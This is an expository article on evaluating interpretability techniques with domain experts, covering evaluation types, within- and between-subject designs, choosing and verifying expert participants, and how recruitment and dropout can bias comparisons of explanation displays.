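# Comparing interpretability techniques with domain experts: recruitment, fair tasks and what small studies can show

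## What an expert comparison of interpretability techniques is, and why few are done

An expert comparison of interpretability techniques is an experiment in which professionals, such as radiologists, fraud analysts or sleep technicians, work through cases from their own field with help from a machine-learning model. The experimenter varies what they are shown about how the model reached its output. If they make better decisions with one display than with another, or than with the output alone, that is evidence in favour of the first display.

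In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, for example, 101 radiologists diagnosed patients from short written cases with images. They received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. Some saw only the model's diagnosis, some saw a ranked list of its five most likely diagnoses, and some saw a diagnosis with the model's written reasoning. The researchers compared the groups' accuracy.

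People ask for such displays because they cannot follow the models unaided. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* points out that neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees are hard for a clinician to interpret. Yet by late 2024, about two-thirds of physicians in an American Medical Association survey used some form of machine learning in their practice. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for explanations to incompleteness, meaning that nobody can list every way in which a complex system might be unsafe or unfair. A good accuracy score therefore leaves something unchecked, and a person who can see the model's reasons may catch it. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs explanations; machines that sort mail by postal code work without them. Whether a particular display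 helps a particular professional has to be tested, and for most techniques nobody has tried to do this with professionals.

### What the techniques show

An interpretability technique is a method that shows a person something about how a model reaches its outputs, and an explanation is what it shows. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. This definition is broad, and their catalogue has 14 categories, including decision trees, plain text and "other". An explanation can be local, about a single prediction, or global, about the model as a whole.

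Feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the model's output up or down. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The weights of that simple model are the scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It treats the features as the players, so the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Suppose a fraud model's average output is 0.10 and its output for this transaction is 0.80. The analyst might see a SHAP chart with three bars: +0.45 for the amount, +0.30 for a foreign card and −0.05 for a long-standing account. Adding these to the average gives the model's output, 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.80.

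A saliency map does the same for an image such as a scan, using a heatmap that is brightest where the pixels mattered most to the output. Explanation by example, or by prototype, shows other cases alongside the current one, either similar cases or ones typical of a class. A counterfactual describes what would have to be different for the output to change, for instance that the model would have passed the transaction if the amount had been under £200. Nauta and colleagues don't give counterfactuals their own category, because they differ from other explanations in the question they address but are still presented as text, images or lists of features.

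The choice of technique can affect what people do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants who got explanations by example agreed with the model's advice at a mean rate of 0.76, against 0.63 for those who got feature contributions. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since a display that led people to follow bad advice would also score well. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which counterfactual explanations improved 12 radiology residents' understanding of an image classifier's decisions more than saliency maps did. That improvement in understanding the classifier may or may not carry over to reading scans.

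### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do their real task. If the model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose it, and the researcher measures the end result, such as errors caught, new facts found or less discrimination. The study can use the exact task or a simpler or partial version, which shortens the session and makes more people willing to take part. The radiologists who worked from written cases did a partial version, since they had no patient to question. With either version, experts' time is expensive and the experiment is easy to get wrong, but no other kind of evaluation tests whether the system serves its purpose.

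Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline for such studies, which is how well explanations from other humans help people with the same task. A one-point gain in accuracy from a saliency map, for example, would look less impressive if a colleague's two-line note on the same scans raised accuracy by six points.

A human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. The researcher might show two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would give a different output. This kind of study is cheaper, has a large pool of possible participants, and suits general questions, such as which formats people can understand under time pressure. It is weaker evidence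 of whether an explanation is useful, because the participants have no real job to do. The task may also change how they think. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which stand-in tasks forced participants to attend to the explanation explicitly, whereas someone making a real decision would absorb it in passing.

A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants and instead uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a rule list, or how much the output changes when the researcher deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest. It takes computing time but no ethics application, so it is the natural choice for a technique that is still changing every week. But someone must already have shown that the formula tracks something that benefits people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these measures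 are most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the class of model.

Nauta and colleagues collect arguments against treating the expert study as the best of these methods and the others as less demanding substitutes, and at least one of the arguments is strong. An explanation can seem plausible to a person and still be false about the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture. Such a map looks sensible because it follows the shapes in the image, whatever the model has learned, and a radiologist has no way to notice. A computer test can detect the problem by scrambling the model's internal weights and producing the map again. If the map stays the same, it does not reflect what the model has learned. If it changes, it may still be wrong, so the test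 can show that a technique fails but not that it works. Other authors cited in the same review object that studies with people favour simple explanations that match what participants already expect over those that reflect the network.

An expert study measures whether people work better with a technique's display, so a technique could pass while misdescribing the model. It probably makes sense to run the quick checks first, since there is little point in having radiologists evaluate a map that a ten-minute script would have ruled out.

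### Cases, conditions and designs

A case is one item that a participant judges, such as a scan, a patient record or a transaction. A condition is one version of the set-up under comparison, and the choice of conditions determines what a study can find out. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports on 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction plus a saliency map. Because the study included a prediction-only condition, the researchers could see that 5.2 points of the six-point gain came with the prediction and 0.8 with the map, and they concluded that the map added no accuracy. Without that condition, they might have credited the whole gain to explainable AI. They also found that 31% of the changes participants made to their decisions because of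 the explanation were for the worse.

In a within-subject design, each participant works under every condition. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) used this design with eight professional sleep scorers. They marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain-wave recordings, by hand, with an opaque model, and with a transparent version of the same model. Each scorer covered about twelve hours of recordings. A scorer who tends to be strict is strict in every condition, so the strictness cancels out when the conditions are compared. The drawback is that nobody can judge the same recording afresh three times, so the researcher has to find different stretches of equal difficulty, and what a scorer learns under one condition may affect their work in the next.

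In a between-subject design, each participant works under only one condition. Nothing carries over from one condition to another, but differences between people add noise to the comparison of techniques, so the design needs many participants. The GPT-4 study had enough, with 101 radiologists making 20 assessments each, or 2,020 in total. Kraft and colleagues had only eight scorers. Splitting them across three groups would have left two or three in each, and one unusually careful person could have decided the result.

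Kraft and colleagues found that when scorers used the assistance to check work they had already done, the transparent version gave a median improvement of roughly 30% over the opaque one in detecting individual arousals, though transparency also made scoring slower. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. But the transparent version combined several things, among them feature attributions, confidence scores and the model's decision threshold. The study shows that the combination helped, but it was not designed to test which part did, or whether a rival technique would have done better.

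### How rare expert studies are

The figure that people quote for the share of explainable-AI evaluations that reach experts is about 5%, and it needs some untangling. Nauta and colleagues gathered papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a new technique. A third of these offered nothing but anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. 22% included a study with people, "of which 23%" used domain experts. The second percentage is a share of the first:

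- 22% of 312 is about 69 papers that tested with people
- 23% of 69 is about 16 papers that tested with domain experts
- 16 of 312 is about 5%

*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) lists the 22% and the 23% side by side, as if both were shares of all papers, which would mean that more papers tested with experts than with people at all. Kraft and colleagues report the 5% correctly but credit it to two reviews, Nauta's and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) by Rong, Leemann and colleagues. Rong and colleagues take their own figure, about 20% for studies with people, from Nauta's count, so the evidence comes from a single count that stops at 2020.

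The count also excludes many studies by design, because it covers only papers that introduce a technique and appear at AI conferences. It would miss a team that tested an existing technique such as LIME with nurses and published in a medical journal. The review that describes the neurosurgeons found 37 studies of attribution methods in medical imaging. It reports that these make up 72.5% of its literature, which implies about 51 studies in total. Expert studies are therefore rare relative to the number of techniques, though at least one field has dozens of them.

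A newer count found a much lower share of papers with human testing. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They narrowed the search to 253 papers with signs of human testing, read those, and accepted 128, or 0.7% of the total, as validating explainability with humans.

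That number is best treated as a lower bound. The narrower search looked in titles and abstracts for a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "radiologist", so the search would have missed an abstract like that of Kraft and colleagues, which describes a "user study" with eight practitioners. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues, who read their papers one by one, got 22%. Some of that gap must come from the different pools of papers, but I would guess that much of it comes from the search terms.

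The count also does not separate experts from students, a split that Suh and colleagues leave for later work. They did notice that many of the 128 papers recruited college students, some for tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some papers had only two or three domain experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Some researchers compared their explanation with a plainly worse baseline that contained grammatical errors or flawed logic.

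### The obstacles

Suresh and colleagues found much the same pattern in 58 papers on interpretability and its users. Researchers most often evaluate a technique by showing examples of its output, and next most often with crowd workers or stand-in tasks. Suresh and colleagues call application-grounded studies the gold standard but write that they are still rarely used. They suggest this is partly because such studies are hard to design, and name three difficulties. This explanation is an informed opinion based on a close reading of the literature, as they did not survey researchers about why they avoid experts. Expense surely matters too.

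One difficulty is that researchers have little principled guidance on whom to recruit when the real situation calls for specific expertise. A team testing a diagnostic aid, for example, has to decide whether it needs specialists or whether residents or even medical students would do, and on what grounds. Suresh and colleagues classify kinds of knowledge to help with that decision.

Another difficulty is finding a task that fairly tests how useful each technique is. If fraud analysts are asked which feature mattered most to the model, those with an attribution chart can read off the answer, while those with a set of similar transactions have to infer it. If they are asked what would have to change for the transaction to pass, those with a counterfactual explanation can read off the answer instead.

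Even after a team has found experts and chosen a task, it can still be hard to tell how the results generalise or what they should change in later work. For example, eight sleep scorers did better with one transparent model on one kind of recording, but it is unclear how much that should count for a sleep laboratory with different software, or for a cardiologist.

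## Who counts as a domain expert, and who can stand in

A domain expert is someone with the knowledge that the real task calls for, so a team needs to define that knowledge before recruiting. Earlier writers mostly placed people on a scale from novice to expert or sorted them by role. Suresh and colleagues object to both approaches, because a single scale doesn't show which skills someone is good at, and a role can include people who know very different things. For instance, "model consumer" covers both a doctor and her patient.

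### The knowledge grid

They instead propose a grid with three types of knowledge along one side. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, which people acquire through long schooling. Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply the theory, often with tools, and people learn it by demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge, which is hard to write down, comes from taking part in a field or community and includes memories of particular events and shared values.

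The other side shows what the knowledge is about, which may be machine learning, the data domain or the milieu. The data domain is the subject matter of the model's data, such as chest medicine, and how to work with that data. The milieu is the setting where a person encounters the model, from the room they sit in to the society around it. Four people would fall roughly as follows.

| Person and task | Machine learning | Data domain | Milieu |
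|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist checking chest X-rays | Usually little theory; some habits from other clinical software | Formal, instrumental and personal: anatomy, years of reading scans, remembered mistakes | Knows the queue, the night shift and who answers for an error |
| Medical student, same task | Usually little | Much of the formal knowledge, little practice | Has seen wards but carries no responsibility there |
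| Machine-learning engineer, same task | Formal, instrumental and personal: the mathematics, the toolkits, tricks for training models | Whatever the dataset has taught | Knows how software gets into hospitals, less about how staff use it |
| Loan applicant questioning a refusal | Usually none | Personal: own income, debts and payment history | Personal: dealings with banks, what happened to friends who applied |

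Each entry applies only to the task named. If a bank refuses the radiologist a mortgage, her role there is that of a loan applicant. Most novice-to-expert scales would put loan applicants at the bottom, but they are the experts in a test of whether an explanation helps people contest a refusal.

Knowledge from one cell of the grid can also apply in another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors asked for a primer on AI but already understood that a model's output would not be perfect, because they had worked with other clinical technologies. The grid puts skill in analysing data under the data domain, together with knowledge of the subject. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count it separately from domain and AI knowledge. The distinction matters for something like a SHAP chart, which a doctor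 who knows the disease well can still misread.

### Job title, years of service and skill

A job title is sometimes poor evidence of what somebody knows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, recruited 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire the public for online studies. Everyone took a training module on effective praise, which credits a student's effort and goes beyond "good job". They then judged whether tutors' replies to students met that standard. Without help from a model, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the Prolific group 71.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

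Neither figure is impressive, because 13 of the 20 replies in each set were effective and a participant who answered "effective" every time would have scored 65%. The module may have brought the public up to the tutors' level, or tutoring may never have taught the tutors this particular judgement. Testing participants before the module would have distinguished between these explanations.

Years of experience can also be a misleading sign of expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada chest X-rays and advice, and asked them to diagnose the patients. The group consisted of 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. The radiologists had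 2.2 times the other physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis, while years of experience made no detectable difference (an odds ratio of 0.99 per year, p = 0.27). In this study, specialty would have been a better eligibility criterion than ten years in practice.

Doctors within one specialty differ too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists, whose mean accuracy rose from 79.9% with a model's output alone to 82.7% with explanations added. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of that variation is probably chance, but being a dermatologist still seems to be only a rough guide to who benefits.

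### The argument for using real experts

The case against stand-ins runs as follows:

1. How useful an explanation is depends on what the person reading it already knows.
2. Stand-ins know different things from the people the technique is for.
3. So a good result with stand-ins does not show that the technique is useful to those people.

There is decent evidence that the usefulness of explanations depends on prior knowledge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system's answers to problems were correct, and rated how familiar they were with each problem. They did best with only the AI's solution on problems where they knew the answer immediately, but did much better with explanations on problems they could not solve. The researchers had chosen people without expertise in the subjects, so the result concerns familiarity with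 individual problems, which is a very limited form of expertise.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people group information into chunks, and that experience determines the chunks. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions where someone else sees two unrelated items, so the clinician has fewer chunks to keep track of in the same list of factors. They also expect that experts may prefer a larger explanation that confirms facts they know to a small, opaque one. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from their survey that people with more domain knowledge rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose users differed in experience, and reported that experience affected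 confidence, trust and perceived usefulness, among other things.

Stand-ins may also rate explanations differently from experts. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more favourably than experts did, and the experts were more critical of missing detail. The difference in ratings fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.082), but it suggests that students' ratings could overstate how satisfied doctors would be.

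It is less clear that the effect is large between one group of professionals and another. Gaube and colleagues come closest to testing this. Each physician saw some X-rays with arrows pointing to the area behind the suggested diagnosis, and some without. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The paper's title attributes the benefit to the non-specialists. However, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ, and the regression model estimated a single effect of arrows for all the physicians. The gap between the gains is 2.25 points, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published p-values, of about −5 to +9, so there may be no difference between the groups.

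The radiologists also had little room to improve. They reached 94.6% when the arrows came with advice labelled as AI, and they too seemed to improve substantially on the hardest case. A radiologist on the research team had drawn the arrows, and the advice was always right, so accuracy meant agreeing with the advice. The study is good evidence about how doctors respond to correct advice, but it provides little evidence on whether specialists would be better at catching a model's mistakes.

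Other recent comparisons don't isolate how expertise affects people's use of explanations. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, found that lung specialists and other physicians both made better predictions for lung-cancer patients on immunotherapy when they had the tool. The tool provides both a prediction and an explanation, so the prediction alone may account for the improvement in both groups. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin disease, while 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. If the two groups respond differently to explanations, the cause could be a difference between the people or between the tasks.

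Stand-ins almost by definition know different things from domain experts, but the differences may not matter. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* cites evidence that clinicians sometimes show the same biases as the general population, including overconfidence and automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily). If such a bias determines how people respond to a display, a student might be as good a participant as a consultant.

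Shared biases can still differ in strength. When the model's advice was wrong, Chen and colleagues' tutors gave the wrong answer about 70% of the time and the Prolific group about 80%, averaged over the four versions of the screen that included advice. Without advice, both groups got such cases wrong a little over half the time. Wrong advice therefore raised the error rate by roughly 18 percentage points for the tutors and roughly 26 for the Prolific group. But the tutors also overrode correct advice, which left them less accurate overall, at 71.2% against 74.7%. Anyone who used the Prolific group to predict the tutors' behavior would have overestimated how often tutors follow the model's advice.

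Doshi-Velez and Kim disagree with the argument's conclusion. They hold that the type of evaluation should match the claim, so lay participants can be suitable when the claim is about explanations in general. For such claims, an abstract task has an advantage over a real one because the researcher can control its complexity. A researcher who wants to know whether people follow a list of three factors faster than a list of ten doesn't need radiologists and may learn more from a study without them.

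Another argument for stand-ins is that a comparison of techniques needs only the ranking to carry over from one group to the other. If every technique helps students twice as much as it helps doctors, the best technique for students is also the best for doctors. But researchers have to check that the ranking carries over, and in Chen and colleagues' study it may not have. Compared with the model's label alone, a written reason added 2.3 points to the tutors' accuracy and highlighted phrases added 0.4. For the Prolific group, the written reason added 0.6 points and the highlighting 2.0. None of these effects was statistically significant, so the reversed ranking may be noise, but a team with only the Prolific data would have chosen highlighting with no sign that tutors might differ.

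The argument is strong against a claim such as "this map helps radiologists find tumours" when no radiologist has tried the map, but much weaker against general claims about what people can read and follow.

### When students can replace doctors

Suresh and colleagues apply the grid to the choice of stand-ins. They suggest that if a team cannot recruit enough doctors to test a diagnostic aid, residents or medical students might also be suitable, because they share the doctors' formal knowledge of medicine.

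Students can stand in for domain experts when the explanation draws only on formal knowledge. Suppose a model predicts kidney failure from blood tests, and the explanation gives raised creatinine as the main factor. A fourth-year medical student knows that failing kidneys let creatinine build up in the blood, so they can judge whether the reason makes sense about as well as a doctor can.

Suppose the explanation is a set of three earlier X-rays with confirmed pneumonia, shown beside the current one. To use it, the student has to judge whether the shadows really match, a skill people learn by reading scans. A radiologist might notice that one patient was lying at an angle and discard that image, while the student relies on it. If the rival technique is a written reason, the student may well do better with the text and the radiologist with the images. The choice of participants would then determine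 which technique did better in the study.

Gaube and colleagues' results suggest that this missing practice can matter a lot. Their internal and emergency physicians were qualified doctors or residents who saw chest X-rays at work, but their odds of a correct diagnosis were less than half the radiologists'. A student would presumably do worse. Residents in the right specialty, however, already do the job under supervision, and Gaube and colleagues counted them as practising physicians. For an X-ray study, a final-year radiology resident is probably a better stand-in than a cardiologist with twenty years' experience.

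Students also work under different conditions from practising doctors. They have no patients waiting and don't have to justify a diagnosis to anyone. A student with a free afternoon may read with interest a two-paragraph explanation that a doctor at the end of a night shift would skip, so students' reading times and usefulness ratings are particularly suspect.

Under the grid, people who look overqualified can also be unsuitable participants. Suresh and colleagues warn that a study of explanations for loan decisions may not reflect real use if the participants lack the applicants' personal knowledge of the milieu. A bank's credit analysts know far more about lending than applicants do, but they don't learn from their work what it is like to need the money and read the refusal at home.

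### Experts in an invented domain

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, avoided the recruitment problem by inventing a domain that nobody knew. Their program, Two4Two, draws abstract animals from eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs set towards the middle of its body, while a "Stretchy" has that pair set outwards. In the training images, the researchers correlated colour and block shape with the type of animal, so that a model would probably pick them up, and varied background and posture independently of it. They then trained an image classifier and asked participants which of five attributes were relevant to it.

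In an invented domain, researchers can test which attributes affect a classifier's predictions. They could redraw any animal with a single attribute changed and see what the classifier did, which nobody can do as freely with a real patient's X-ray. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, not far below block shape, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers treated background as irrelevant.

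In the main study, 240 people from Prolific with academic degrees each worked with one of three displays:

- a baseline without any explanation technique, consisting of 50 images sorted by how strongly the classifier's output favoured Peeky or Stretchy
- counterfactuals, in which rows of images showed an animal changing gradually as the classifier's output moved from one type to the other
- "concepts", which were highlighted image regions that an algorithm had grouped by the classifier's internal activity

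Participants first watched three tutorial videos, each under four minutes long, and answered comprehension questions. Anyone who failed a set of questions twice was excluded.

The counterfactual group was correct 84.5% of the time, the baseline group 80.8% and the concepts group 32.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between counterfactuals and baseline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people notice colour, which 82.3% judged correctly against 59.2% with the baseline, but the counterfactual group did worse on background (79.0% against 95.8%). The counterfactual images had altered the background very slightly, and some participants mistook the change for a clue.

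The design can distinguish a bad display from a usable one with participants who are easy to find. But in those few minutes they learned only definitions, which are formal knowledge, and had almost no practice and no past cases to remember. Sixt and colleagues intended this, because prior knowledge would have confounded their comparison. In an expert study, participants use their prior knowledge to interpret the explanation. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight the hospital's label in the corner of a scan knows at once that something is wrong with the model. She may also be so sure of a diagnosis that she reads a vague heatmap as confirmation. Participants who had just learned about Peeky were unlikely to do either.

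The participants were also a selected group, as only 192 of the roughly 385 people who started, or about half, were included. The researchers turned away and replaced 145 people, mostly through checks built into the tutorial. They later removed 48 of the 240 who finished because their written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding.

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably do badly on natural images with similar features. This is convincing for the concept display, because highlighting a region cannot show whether its colour or its shape mattered, and medical training would not fix that. The counterfactuals worked about as well as the baseline for people with no prior beliefs about the animals. This success is harder to generalise to radiologists, who have many prior beliefs about lungs.

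### Writing an eligibility rule

A team can turn these considerations into a rule before it recruits anyone. It goes through the cells of the grid and lists the knowledge that the task and the explanations use. For each item, it notes whether the proposed stand-ins might lack that knowledge and how it will check, preferably with something more reliable than the participant's word. The list might look like this for a study in which radiologists look for pneumonia with a model's help, comparing heatmaps with similar past cases as explanations.

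| Knowledge the task uses | Final-year radiology resident | Medical student | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How pneumonia and its imitators look on an X-ray (formal, data domain) | Has it | Has part of it | Specialist register, or a letter from the training programme |
| Spotting faint shadows, adjusting contrast in the viewer (instrumental, data domain) | Mostly has it | Lacks it | A test on 20 scans without the model |
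| Memory of earlier patients and mistakes (personal, data domain) | Has some | Lacks it | Department's count of chest X-rays reported in the past year |
| Pressure of a real reading list (milieu) | Has it | Lacks it | Current post with reporting duties, confirmed by the department |
| What a heatmap does and does not show (instrumental, machine learning) | May lack it, as may a consultant | May lack it | Comprehension questions after the training |

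Here students lack exactly what the similar cases require, so the rule should exclude them. Residents' gaps are small enough to accept if the team reports results for residents and consultants separately.

Half of the 20 scans in the test should show pneumonia, so that someone who gives the same answer every time scores 10, not the 13 that Chen and colleagues' mix of cases would have allowed. With a pass mark of 15, the test would screen out nearly everyone who cannot do the task at all, but it would be poor at separating middling readers from good ones. About 2% of pure guessers would pass, as would about 42% of people whose true accuracy is 70%, and about 7% of readers whose true accuracy is 85% would fail.

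Only stand-ins should have to reach the pass mark, because they don't hold a post that shows they are qualified. For people who do hold the post, the team should record the score and use it in the analysis. If the team turned away practising radiologists who scored 14, its sample would be more skilled than the workforce that will use the system.

The finished rule could then be that participants must be consultant radiologists or final-year radiology residents, must currently report chest X-rays, and must have reported at least 500 in the past twelve months according to their department's records. Residents would also need to score at least 15 out of 20 on the unaided test. The figure of 500 is a judgement, and the team should record its reason for choosing it.

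## Finding experts, and who says no

Once a team has written its eligibility rule, it has to find people who meet it. It can reach only some of them, and of those, some will refuse and others will agree but not finish. These losses can be large. Danilova and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers*, report that one earlier team got 40 participants out of 1,600 students, and that another sent about 50,000 emails and got 302 completed responses, or 0.6%.

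A small sample makes a comparison of techniques imprecise. If the people who drop out differ from those who stay, the worse technique can also appear better.

### How losses can change the winner

The pneumonia study from the eligibility rule compares heatmaps with similar past cases. Suppose 400 radiologists in the team's region meet the rule, half of them keen on AI and half wary of it. Suppose also that keen radiologists gain 6 percentage points of accuracy from the heatmap, compared with seeing the model's prediction alone, while wary ones ignore it and gain nothing. Similar cases would raise everyone's accuracy by 4 points over the same baseline, because people can compare the images themselves whatever they think of the model.

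The team advertises through a digital-imaging group, which keen radiologists are more likely to have joined than wary ones. Of those it reaches, 40% of the keen and 20% of the wary agree to take part. Half of the wary radiologists who agree later drop out, as do a sixth of the keen ones.

| Stage | Keen | Wary | Average gain from heatmap | Average gain from similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify | 200 | 200 | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
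| Reached | 120 | 80 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Agree | 48 | 16 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Finish | 40 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Similar cases are better by one point among all 400 radiologists, but heatmaps are better by one point among the 48 who finish. Assigning participants to displays at random doesn't correct this, because it only makes the groups within the sample similar to each other. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would narrow the margin of error around the same wrong answer.

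The ranking changes here because the two kinds of radiologist respond differently to the two displays. If being wary had halved the benefit of both, refusals would have inflated the gains but left the order unchanged. A team can guard against this by asking participants about their attitude to AI and weighting each group by its share of the profession, which in this example recovers the 3.0 and 4.0. But the team would have to know that half of all radiologists are wary, and its estimate for that half would come from eight wary radiologists who were still willing to join.

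Dropouts can also make two equally useful displays appear to differ. Suppose neither a heatmap nor a set of similar cases affects accuracy, and that keen radiologists are right 80% of the time and wary ones 90%. Each display is shown to a separate group of 24 keen and 8 wary radiologists, so both groups should average 82.5%. If all eight wary radiologists in the heatmap group leave because the heatmap irritates them, that group's average falls to 80%, and the similar cases appear to be 2.5 points better.

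### Where to look

A company whose staff do the task can supply participants whose skill is in little doubt. Most of Kraft and colleagues' eight sleep scorers worked for firms that provide sleep diagnostics to hospitals and laboratories. An employer knows what work its staff do and can release them during working hours. But it usually has few people to offer, and they share software and habits, which favours a display that happens to suit the firm's way of working. Staff may also hesitate to criticise a model that their firm sells. Company staff are not always eager to volunteer, either. One reason the sleep scorers gave for taking part was that others had not been interested.

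Conferences and professional societies reach people from many employers. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, wanted experts to try an interface that shows the trade-offs in models predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They began recruiting at a conference on fairness in machine learning and asked their recruits there for more names. This brought them six people with backgrounds in criminal law, justice, public policy and statistics, who each took part for about half an hour without pay. All six answered the comprehension questions correctly and easily. One would expect that of people who attend such a conference or know someone who does, so the result is little guide to how well a judge without those connections would understand the interface. A society's general mailing list should give a less skewed sample, although members who answer an email about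 AI will still tend to be those interested in it.

Many teams start with people they know. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with the information an AI system gives them. They recruited through online messages and their own contacts, then used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. This is easy, and a busy doctor is more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger, but colleagues and friends resemble one another. Three of the five teachers already taught AI in some form and the other two wanted to, so the sample included no teacher who was indifferent to the subject. That does limited harm in a study that aims to catalogue possible actions, but it could decide the result of a comparison of techniques, as in the example above.

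Another option is a paid panel such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For the other half of their work, Yu and colleagues recruited 301 people from Mechanical Turk in August 2019. They accepted adults living in the United States who had completed more than 100 jobs and had an approval rate of at least 95%. The study took 28.6 minutes on average and paid $4, plus up to $1.20 for correct answers, so participants received at most about $1,565 in total. No other channel offers so many people so cheaply, but these were members of the public. Specialists are scarce on such panels and hard to tell from people who falsely claim to be specialists.

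| Channel | Reach | Cost | Speed | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner company | Its own staff, often a handful | Staff time, perhaps a fee | Slow to arrange, quick afterwards | One employer's tools and habits; reluctance to criticise its product |
| Society or conference | Many employers, but few people reply | Low for invitations, then a fee or goodwill | Weeks or months | People already interested in the topic |
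| Contacts and snowballing | As far as the team's acquaintances go | Low | Quick start, then slower | People who resemble the team and one another |
| Paid panel | Very wide for the public, narrow for specialists | A fee per person, plus the cost of checks | Days or weeks | People with time to spare; false claims of expertise |

Recruitment channels have different biases, so a team with the resources should use two and report the results for each. If heatmaps do better among a company's staff than among members of a professional society, the team learns that the ranking depends on who takes part, which it could not have learned from a single channel.

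### Checking claims of expertise

Mansi and colleagues required the doctors in their study to have a medical degree and to have at least begun residency, and checked this by correspondence before each interview. Where a profession keeps a register, the register is better evidence. Anyone can copy a name and number from a public register, so the team should also write to the person's work address or talk to them on video. Fraud analysts and programmers usually have no register, so the team needs an employer's confirmation or a test.

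Danilova and colleagues developed such a test for programmers, with questions that are quick for people who can program and hard for everyone else. An earlier survey had shown the need for one, as only 33 of 129 "programmers" from a panel solved a simple programming item. In a trial of the new questions, 42% of the self-declared programmers scored below the weakest programmer whose skill had been verified. The researchers also tested the questions on people paid to cheat, and considered time limits of 30 to 60 seconds, which leave little opportunity to look up an answer. Their most reliable questions took the longest to answer. A follow-up, *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022), showed that with a time limit a question could be quicker and still reliable.

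Rare specialties need much stricter checks than common skills. If a panel of 10,000 people includes 20 radiologists, and 1% of the others would falsely claim to be radiologists for a well-paid study, about 120 people will claim the title and only one in six will be telling the truth. The 20-scan test from the eligibility rule, with its pass mark of 15, would let through about 19 of the 20 radiologists. If the 100 pretenders guess, about two of them would also pass, so roughly 90% of those who pass would be radiologists. But if the pretenders show the scans to a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, about 42 of them would pass, and radiologists would make up less than a third of the sample.

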